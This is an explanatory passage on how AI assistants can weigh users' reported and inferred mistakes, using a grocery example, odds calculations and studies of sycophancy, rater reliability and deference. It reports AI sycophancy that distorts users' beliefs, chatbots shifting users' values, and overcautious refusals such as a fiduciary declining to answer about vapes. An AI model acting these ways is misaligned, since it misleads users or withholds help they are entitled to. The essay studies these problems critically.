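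*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 American users with the users' own rankings of 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. A language model identified the values expressed in each post. Posts from accounts people followed fitted their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm promoted among those posts correlated at −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

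Users didn't fully notice the mismatch. When asked which values the algorithm promoted, both Democrats and Republicans described the feed as closer to their own values than it was. A survey of satisfied users would therefore have understated the problem.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that arguments are partly responsible. The posts that people liked or reposted generally fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Code that the platform published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people reply to posts they object to, the algorithm may show them more posts like those. The study didn't test this explanation directly, and its data on individual reactions came from only 149 people. A grocery app could make a similar error if it counted a shopper's complaints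 about crisps as interest in them.

### Sycophancy

A chatbot can write its answer to suit a person, as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o did, rather than just selecting posts that suit them, as a feed does. *Who's in Charge?* found that sycophancy was the most common way Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, and that outright invention was rare. Most of the users in these cases were looking for confirmation, and built further beliefs on it when they got it. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic models made people less willing to repair real conflicts. Someone whose chatbot has taken their side in a quarrel is presumably less likely to call their own behaviour a mistake.

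The researchers also tested a preference model (the reward model in RLHF). They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, and used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each. This did not change the share of disempowering replies much. In one example, a tired and hungry user with a report to finish asked the AI to "just decide for me". The preference model gave a score of 0.838 to a reply that issued orders, and −0.139 to one that recommended the same break for food but left the decision to the user.

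The reply with the higher score wasn't obviously worse. The user had asked for a decision, and people can sensibly delegate small ones. The researchers acknowledge that high approval may partly reflect a lasting human wish to defer. They also found that their automatic grader sometimes classified similar replies differently for no apparent reason.

The training that Liang and colleagues used in their simulated shop also slightly affected sycophancy outside it. One test measures how far a model's answers shift with the user's preferences, so lower scores are better. The original model scored 0.685. Training on immediate ratings raised the score to 0.700, and training on hindsight ratings lowered it to 0.667.

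Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models but hasn't disappeared. It considers further reductions necessary but not sufficient, because users often invite the model to take over their judgement. Its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges, so they can miss influence that builds up over many conversations. The grocery assistant could have the same problem. One remark about tired shoppers is harmless, but if the assistant repeats it every Saturday, the shopper could adopt it as their own explanation.

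### The companies' published standards

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that tell their models to look beyond immediate approval. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. Under the February 2025 version, the assistant was not supposed to say yes to everything, and could push back politely when a request ran counter to the user's best interests. OpenAI calls the Model Spec a "north star" that its systems are still moving towards, and has released tests of how well its models follow it.

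Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. The constitution allows reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. This test is close to the philosophers' idea of endorsement and has the same weakness, because the AI may have influenced the reflection. A user who adopted a conspiracy theory from a chatbot might sincerely endorse relying on that chatbot.

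An assistant that tries to correct for this can easily go too far. *Who's in Charge?* warns that an AI that replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering them, however good its intentions. The grocery assistant can tell the shopper how much salt is in her crisps, a fact she can check on the packet. If it tells her she ought to care about salt and then treats her agreement as evidence that she does, it is learning from its own opinion.

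The assistant would do better to ask her, in neutral terms, what she thinks of her orders before it offers an explanation. It should also record what it has told her, so that it can distinguish a complaint she made unprompted from one that followed its own suggestion. The lists she wrote before it mentioned salt are especially useful, because it can't have influenced them. If she was already leaving crisps off those lists, her Sunday message has some support that didn't come from the assistant.

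## How to weigh a reported mistake against an inferred one

When the shopper's message arrives on Sunday, the assistant already has some idea from her orders whether the crisps were a mistake. It can combine the two kinds of evidence using a rule from probability theory, which requires her hit rate and her false-alarm rate. Both rates depend on what sort of mistake she might have made and on what has happened since.

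### The odds rule

The odds of a mistake are the probability that a choice was a mistake divided by the probability that it wasn't. The assistant starts with the odds it infers from behaviour, called the prior odds, and updates them to get the posterior odds. If she reports a mistake:

posterior odds = prior odds × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

If she has an opportunity to comment and says nothing:

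posterior odds = prior odds × ((1 − hit rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate))

Suppose the assistant infers from her past lists and orders that tonight's crisps have a 0.30 probability of being a mistake, which gives prior odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Suppose also that any mistake would be a slip, such as tapping the wrong packet, and that she reports as mistakes 70 per cent of her slips and 10 per cent of her sound choices. A report then multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.10, or 7, and raises the probability to 0.75. Silence multiplies the odds by 0.30/0.90, or one third, and lowers the probability to 0.125.

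The table applies the same prior to four situations.

| Situation | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Probability of a mistake after a report | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She notices a slip | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| The cause is a bias she can't easily see | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| She judges the order by how it turned out | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| The assistant suggested the diagnosis | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

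These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for grocery shopping. They follow the general pattern of the experiments, in which people caught slips quickly, overlooked many of their biases and judged choices partly by outcomes.

People rarely report a hidden bias, but such a report is stronger evidence than a complaint about a bad outcome, because a report's strength depends only on how many times likelier a person is to make it when it is true than when it is false. If she doesn't mention a bias, the probability that she has it falls only from 0.30 to 0.28. When the assistant has suggested the diagnosis, it learns little if she agrees. If she rejects a suggestion that she would usually accept, the probability falls to 0.10, so the assistant should give more weight to her disagreement than to her agreement.

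The choice formula can't represent all of these situations, because it describes each source's reliability with a single number, β. If the rewards differ by 1 and β is 1, the formula implies a hit rate of 0.73 and a false-alarm rate of 0.27. The two rates add up to 1 for any β, so the formula doesn't fit a shopper whose rates are both low because she overlooks most of her biases and seldom complains about sound choices.

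The assistant often won't know which situation it is in. If it thinks she is equally likely to have noticed a slip or to be reacting to a bad outcome, it should average the rates before applying the rule. The averaged rates are 0.65 and 0.25, which give a probability of 0.53 that a choice she reports as a mistake was one.

### When to act on the answer

The assistant can make two errors. It can override a sound choice, or it can leave a mistake in place. Overriding has the lower expected cost when the probability of a mistake is above this threshold:

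threshold = cost of a wrong override / (cost of a wrong override + cost of a missed mistake)

If a wrong override is twice as bad as a missed mistake, the probability of a mistake must be at least 2/3 to justify an override. With a prior probability of 0.30, a report meets that threshold only if it is at least 4.7 times as likely after a mistake as after a sound choice. Of the four reports, only the noticed slip does, so only that report justifies acting without asking her anything more. The margin is small, because if her false-alarm rate were 0.20 instead of 0.10, the probability of a mistake after a report would be 0.60, and the assistant should leave the order alone.

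The threshold depends on what the assistant is about to do. If it only stops suggesting crisps, and she can restore them with one tap, a wrong override might be half as bad as a missed mistake. The threshold is then 1/3. All four reports pass it, and none of the silences do. The threshold should be higher if the assistant is going to reclassify months of orders as mistakes and infer that she dislikes salty food, because she may never notice an error.

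The same losses can be used to decide whether to ask her a question. If a missed mistake counts as a loss of 1, leaving the crisps alone after a complaint about a bad outcome has an expected loss of 0.39. A perfectly reliable answer would remove all of that loss, so the assistant should ask when the interruption would be a smaller loss to her. Immediately after she reports a slip, however, asking "Are you sure?" would mostly get the same answer again and reduce the expected loss very little.

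### What the rule takes for granted

The assistant can't measure the shopper's hit rate without knowing which of her choices were mistakes, and that is what it is trying to find out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the same problem for β. Developers can't identify it from feedback alone and need a calibration task with a known reward function, like the grid game Ghosal and colleagues used. The assistant could perhaps calibrate on obvious slips, by counting how often she corrects an order for ten cartons of milk when her list says one. But that wouldn't show how often she reports a bias or a craving.

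The rule also assumes that a report adds evidence the prior doesn't already include. Suppose one complaint alone multiplies the odds by 1.5, and she complains about a bad packet of crisps five Sundays in a row. If the assistant treats the complaints as independent, the probability rises to 0.76 and it acts. If she is repeating one thought, the five complaints count as one, and the probability should stay at 0.39. An assistant that forgets its own suggestions makes a worse error. If it proposed the diagnosis but applies the rates for a slip she noticed herself, her agreement raises the probability to 0.75 and the assistant acts on its own guess.

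The prior rests on normative assumptions. Suppose one assistant assumes that her Saturday lists express what she wants and sets the prior probability of a mistake at 0.60, while another trusts her evening orders and sets it at 0.05. After the same report of a slip, the first arrives at 0.91 and the second at 0.27. Seeing more orders needn't bring them together, because both assumptions can fit whatever she buys. More independent reports would bring them together, but only if the assistants agreed on her hit and false-alarm rates.

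Those rates also depend on what counts as a mistake. If it means acting on a desire she didn't want to act on, as in the test drawn from Frankfurt, the shopper will often know she made one. If it means acting against her deeper concerns, as Arpaly's examples suggest, she may be much less likely to know. Her hit rate could therefore be high by one standard and low by the other, and no measurement can show which standard to use.

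### Estimating how reliable each source is

Developers who collect ratings from many people face a similar problem, because some raters are careless and nobody has marked the right answers. One solution is to estimate the rewards and each rater's reliability together. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) describes a system that updates its estimate of each rater's reliability as feedback arrives.

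*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives each rater their own β in the choice formula, from 1 down to −1 for someone who tends to give the opposite of the right answer. The algorithm alternates between estimating the rewards from the current β values and re-estimating the β values from those rewards. Raters who often disagree with reliable raters lose influence.

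The researchers tested it on 250,249 judgements by 4,091 people about which of two faces was older. It ordered 79.21 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01 per cent for a method that weighted everyone equally. The gain may be so small because the dataset's creators had already removed people who failed easy comparisons. When the researchers added simulated spammers until they made up 44.4 per cent of the raters, the methods that estimated reliability did much better than the one that didn't. This advantage shrank when there were few comparisons per rater, because there was little data from which to estimate reliability.

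Even with unlimited data, the algorithm can identify only the product of β and the difference in reward. Doubling every reward and halving every β leaves the predictions unchanged, so Shejole and colleagues fix the scale by convention. Multiplying both by −1 also leaves the predictions unchanged. This gives Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair, in which everyone wants the opposite of what they seem to want and chooses badly. Ruling it out requires an assumption, something like most raters being right more often than wrong.

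An assistant could treat the shopper's evening orders, Saturday lists and Sunday messages as three sets of ratings of the same groceries. If the lists and messages agreed about most groceries and the orders didn't, the assistant would give the orders less weight. But the shopper may write both the lists and the messages in the same virtuous mood, and then their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

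The raters must also want the same thing. *Relatively Rational* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Santos-Rodriguez, 2024) shows how to identify the relative reliability of raters without calibration data, provided that they share the same utilities. That assumption makes sense when they are judging the age of a face, but her evening self and her Saturday self may value crisps differently. The method would then wrongly count a difference in what they want as a difference in reliability.

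A single β for all her evening orders is also too crude if she chooses detergent well and snacks badly. Shejole and colleagues describe an earlier method that adds irrelevant influences to the formula, such as an item's position on the screen. That method would suit a shopper who buys whatever the app lists first, but someone still has to decide which influences are irrelevant.

A less reliable source can still be worth consulting. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that questioning the less rational of several teachers is often more informative. Errors can show how much the difference between two options matters to someone. The assistant might therefore learn from the evening orders how strongly crisps appeal to her, even if it relies on her messages to decide whether that appeal should count.

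### Doubtful diagnoses and valid instructions

Suppose the assistant puts the probability of a mistake at 0.39, and the shopper's message ends with "stop suggesting crisps". The assistant should stop, because she is entitled to decide what goes in her basket, whether or not she is right about her old orders. In Moran's terms, she may be making up her mind as well as reporting on it, so her message can express a firm decision about next week even if it is weak evidence about last month.

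The assistant should therefore record her instruction separately from its estimate of whether her diagnosis is right. It should follow the instruction when deciding whether to suggest crisps, and use the estimate when inferring anything about olives and salted nuts, which she hasn't mentioned. If it kept only one record, it couldn't obey her while doubting her diagnosis.

*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes a related distinction between relying on an assistant and giving it authority. People can have the final choice over what an AI produces and still lack control over what it does for them. A shopper who deletes the crisps from her basket every evening decides what she buys, but not whether her assistant keeps adding them. Her authority is worth more if she can also stop the assistant from adding them.

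Current agents don't always give instructions enough weight. *iPrefBench* included 11 tasks in which the user's request contradicted their usual behaviour. For example, someone who normally takes cheap rides might ask for a premium one. Agents handled the user's preferences worse in these tasks than in the benchmark as a whole, though 11 tasks are too few to measure the difference well.

An instruction can also rest on an error that the assistant caused. If it told the shopper that her crisps contained twice as much salt as they do, and she banned them for that reason, it should correct the figure and ask whether she still wants the ban. It shouldn't quietly lift the ban, because she may have come to prefer going without them.

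### Deference, protection and the good assistant

One argument for deferring to people is that they have to live with the result. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), which discusses chatbots in emotionally sensitive conversations, warns that overriding what people ask for undermines their autonomy and erodes trust, and that very restrictive answers lead them to abandon the system or work around it. A second argument concerns who has the standing to judge. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define what it means for a person to flourish, and leaves the question open. A shop that profits from crisps is a particularly poor judge of whether a customer's complaint about them is sincere.

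Deference has risks too, because what people ask for can harm them. *Adaptive Capitulation* also holds that uncritical compliance abandons a duty of care. Some researchers propose treating an AI as a fiduciary, someone who must put a client's interests first, like a lawyer or trustee. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) considers a user who asks which vape is best. A strict fiduciary might refuse to answer because vaping is unhealthy. The paper favors an adviser who gives guidance and respects the user's decision.

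*Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) describes a compromise for an AI that manages access to a person's brain data. The AI warns the person about the risks or offers a less invasive option, and goes ahead if the person shows real understanding. This works only if the AI doesn't treat disagreement as a failure to understand. Otherwise it could keep refusing until the person agreed with it. Similarly, a grocery assistant could check whether a shopper knows roughly how much salt is in a packet, but it shouldn't require her to agree that the amount is too high.

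These arguments apply to complaints as well as purchases. If a depressed shopper calls every treat a mistake, the argument for deferring to her supports removing the treats, while the argument for protecting her supports checking whether her mood will pass. The assistant has least justification for interfering when it has only inferred a mistake and the shopper denies making one.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that satisfying preferences is the wrong target for a general assistant. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, and those preferences vary with context and change over time. Some changes come from learning, and an assistant could allow for these by aiming at what the person would want if they knew more. Others come from drift, deliberate choice or adapting to bad conditions, which leave the later preferences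 no better informed than the earlier ones. An assistant that aims only to satisfy current preferences would count its own influence on them as a success.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead train an assistant to meet a standard for good assistance, and would let society decide the details of that standard. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants and doesn't assume that a preference in one context holds in another. It helps people make informed choices when options are hard to compare. It recognises that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request, and it lets those values change without manipulating the person.

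They accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, because people can usually weigh quality against cost. The odds rule therefore suits a choice between two brands of crispbread. The evening crisps are a harder case, since her complaint may concern her health and the sort of person she wants to be, and an assistant that knows only her shopping can't judge those.

The proposal still leaves a conflict at eight in the evening. Respect for her autonomy favours adding the crisps, while her values may favour reminding her of her aim first. To decide whether to remind her, the assistant must estimate how likely the crisps are to go against those values, so it needs something like the odds rule after all. If the estimate is doubtful, a good assistant can tell her what it knows and let her choose, whereas a system that maximises expected reward picks the option that scores best.

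### Asking

When an AI is in doubt, the obvious response is to ask the user. *iPrefBench* tested how well agents do this in 130 tasks on a simulated phone. For example, when asked to book "my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent could find the restaurant in the user's history but had to ask for the time and the number of guests. Without special prompting, none of the seven agents obtained more than 44 per cent of the facts that only the user could supply. Between 60 and 77 per cent of their questions were necessary.

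The researchers then had two of the agents look for gaps in the request, and ask about them, before starting work.

| Agent | Messages to the user per task | Needed facts obtained | Requests that were necessary | Tasks fully successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, asking when it chose to | 0.24 | 25.7% | 60.4% | 39.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, asking first | 1.37 | 85.0% | 42.5% | 53.8% |
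| Qwen3.8-27B, asking when it chose to | 0.21 | 21.2% | 70.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, asking first | 0.84 | 69.0% | 60.9% | 35.4% |

Both agents did better but also asked more unnecessary questions. A longer history of the user's behaviour helped agents infer preferences and avoid pointless questions, but it didn't help them recognise what they still didn't know. Agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when the user's preferred option was unavailable. An assistant like these would be more likely to ask the shopper about crisps when they are out of stock than when it has reason to doubt that she wants them.

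Requiring an AI to ask a question every time can make its results worse. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) made GPT-6 Astra ask a simulated user at least one question before acting. The model took 9.5 more steps per case and did worse even on the original requests. The simulated user also became more likely to invent details that weren't part of the task. The agents in *iPrefBench* were told to look for real gaps first, which may be why asking helped them.

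Neither test shows how well asking works when people misjudge themselves. The simulated user in *iPrefBench* almost always answered correctly from a hidden profile, but the shopper may confidently give a false explanation of why she chose crisps. She might find it easier to edit a draft basket than to answer questions about herself. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) recommends something similar for systems that act on the motives they infer, because an AI's authoritative wording can hide how subjective its judgement is.

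### Showing the record and asking again later

If the shopper can't see a bias in a single order, the assistant can show her the pattern. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) tested a system that reads a person's chats and shows which values they express with different people, such as friends or an adviser. Eighteen participants supplied 79 chat logs. Before seeing the results, they recorded how they thought they differed between relationships, and the system's findings matched these perceptions better than chance (an odds ratio of 1.78). The system linked each profile to the conversations behind it so participants could check it.

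Some participants revised their views of themselves after seeing the profiles. They may have noticed something true, or the system may have persuaded them, and the study couldn't show which. The system couldn't have influenced the perceptions they recorded beforehand. So a grocery assistant could ask the shopper how often she thinks she orders crisps before it shows her the actual number.

The forum post *toy model 6 rationality and partial preferences* suggests explaining a contradiction to the person and letting them judge it. The wording of the explanation can affect their answer, so the post recommends looking at their answers to several versions of it. If the shopper sides with her low-salt aim whether the assistant mentions her health or her enjoyment first, the assistant can give her verdict more weight than if she sides with whichever it mentioned last.

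The assistant can also wait and ask again. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's answer straight away, and again after a related event such as a booking confirmation. Over two weeks, eight people rated 182 conversations and reconsidered 71 of them. Their trust ratings changed (p = 0.045), mostly downwards, often because they had checked the answer against other sources. This is weak evidence, because only eight people took part and trust was one of six qualities they rated. The extension doesn't show which of two ratings is correct, but a lower second rating deserves more weight if the person has checked a fact than if they have had bad luck.

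Waiting also helps when an AI may have influenced the person's first answer, because the influence may fade. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), brief conversations with each of three commercial chatbots shifted the values people reported towards openness to change and their own success, and away from tradition and concern for others. The shift had receded by the next task. A short break may therefore be enough after a single conversation, but this result doesn't show how long the effect of a suggestion repeated every week would last.

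### Reversible trials and limits set in advance

If the assistant is still unsure after asking, it could propose leaving crisps out of its suggestions for two weeks, with a button to bring them back. If the trial is a mistake, the shopper can end it at once, so a wrong override does less harm. The trial also produces new evidence. Restoring the crisps on a Saturday morning, when she is rested, is a better sign that she wants them than restoring them on a Thursday evening, when she is tired.

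*SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) tested an adjustable restriction on YouTube. For three weeks, 46 people used an app that showed them YouTube videos. It opened on recommendations in one week and on a search box in another, and in a third week people could switch between the two. The switchable version made people feel more in control and more satisfied, and helped them keep to their goals. This suggests that a restriction can help even when people can lift it, though all the participants had said they wanted to change how they used YouTube.

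A limit that is easy to lift may be too weak for a strong craving. Lukoff and colleagues describe how people click past weak limits, such as a phone's screen-time warning, but abandon tools whose limits are too strict. *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (2026) reports success with a stricter approach. Learners on an online platform could start work only if they had booked a session, and the platform checked whether they kept to it. An earlier randomised trial of unenforced scheduling found no effect. But the two studies took place in different settings, and the newer one wasn't randomised, so enforcement may not explain the difference.

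An assistant can hold people to an intention without blocking them by pointing out when they depart from it, which is a stronger measure than a reminder. In *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a program that asked people what they meant to do on their computers, watched the screen and messaged them when they strayed. The 22 participants spent 10.4 per cent of their time off task with the program, compared with 16.6 per cent when they only got periodic reminders of their intention. They also rated their activity as closer to their intentions with the program (4.44 out of 5, compared with 4.23).

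The first result is less impressive because the language model that measured time off task used the same kind of score that triggered the messages. Participants' own ratings don't have this problem, but the difference in them was small. Participants also found the program more disruptive than the reminders, and called 31 per cent of the 161 detections they commented on incorrect. Choi and colleagues let people dismiss the messages, so a wrong one only interrupted them.

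If a person states an intention in advance, an assistant can also check their later regret against it. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) collected reports on 1,445 social media sessions from 21 people. Regret depended about twice as strongly on the gap between intended and actual time as on session length. But people judged that gap afterwards, and those who regretted a session may have remembered a stricter intention than they'd had. An assistant can avoid this problem by recording the intention beforehand.

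Ahmed and colleagues also tried to predict regret from phone use and smartwatch data before a session began. The predictions were accurate enough to be useful for only 5 of the 19 people with sufficient smartwatch data. An assistant that stepped in whenever it expected regret would therefore misjudge many people. A delay that the person has chosen is safer. Ahmed and colleagues cite a field experiment with 280 people in which a short wait before an app opened, with the option to cancel, reduced openings by 57 per cent over six weeks.

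The shopper could ask for the same delay on crisps after eight in the evening. She may later tell the assistant to drop it, and both instructions are hers. When she sets the delay, she can settle which instruction the assistant should follow, for example by requiring a day's notice to remove it. She could then lift the delay for Friday's guests by giving notice on Thursday, but she couldn't cancel it in the middle of a craving.
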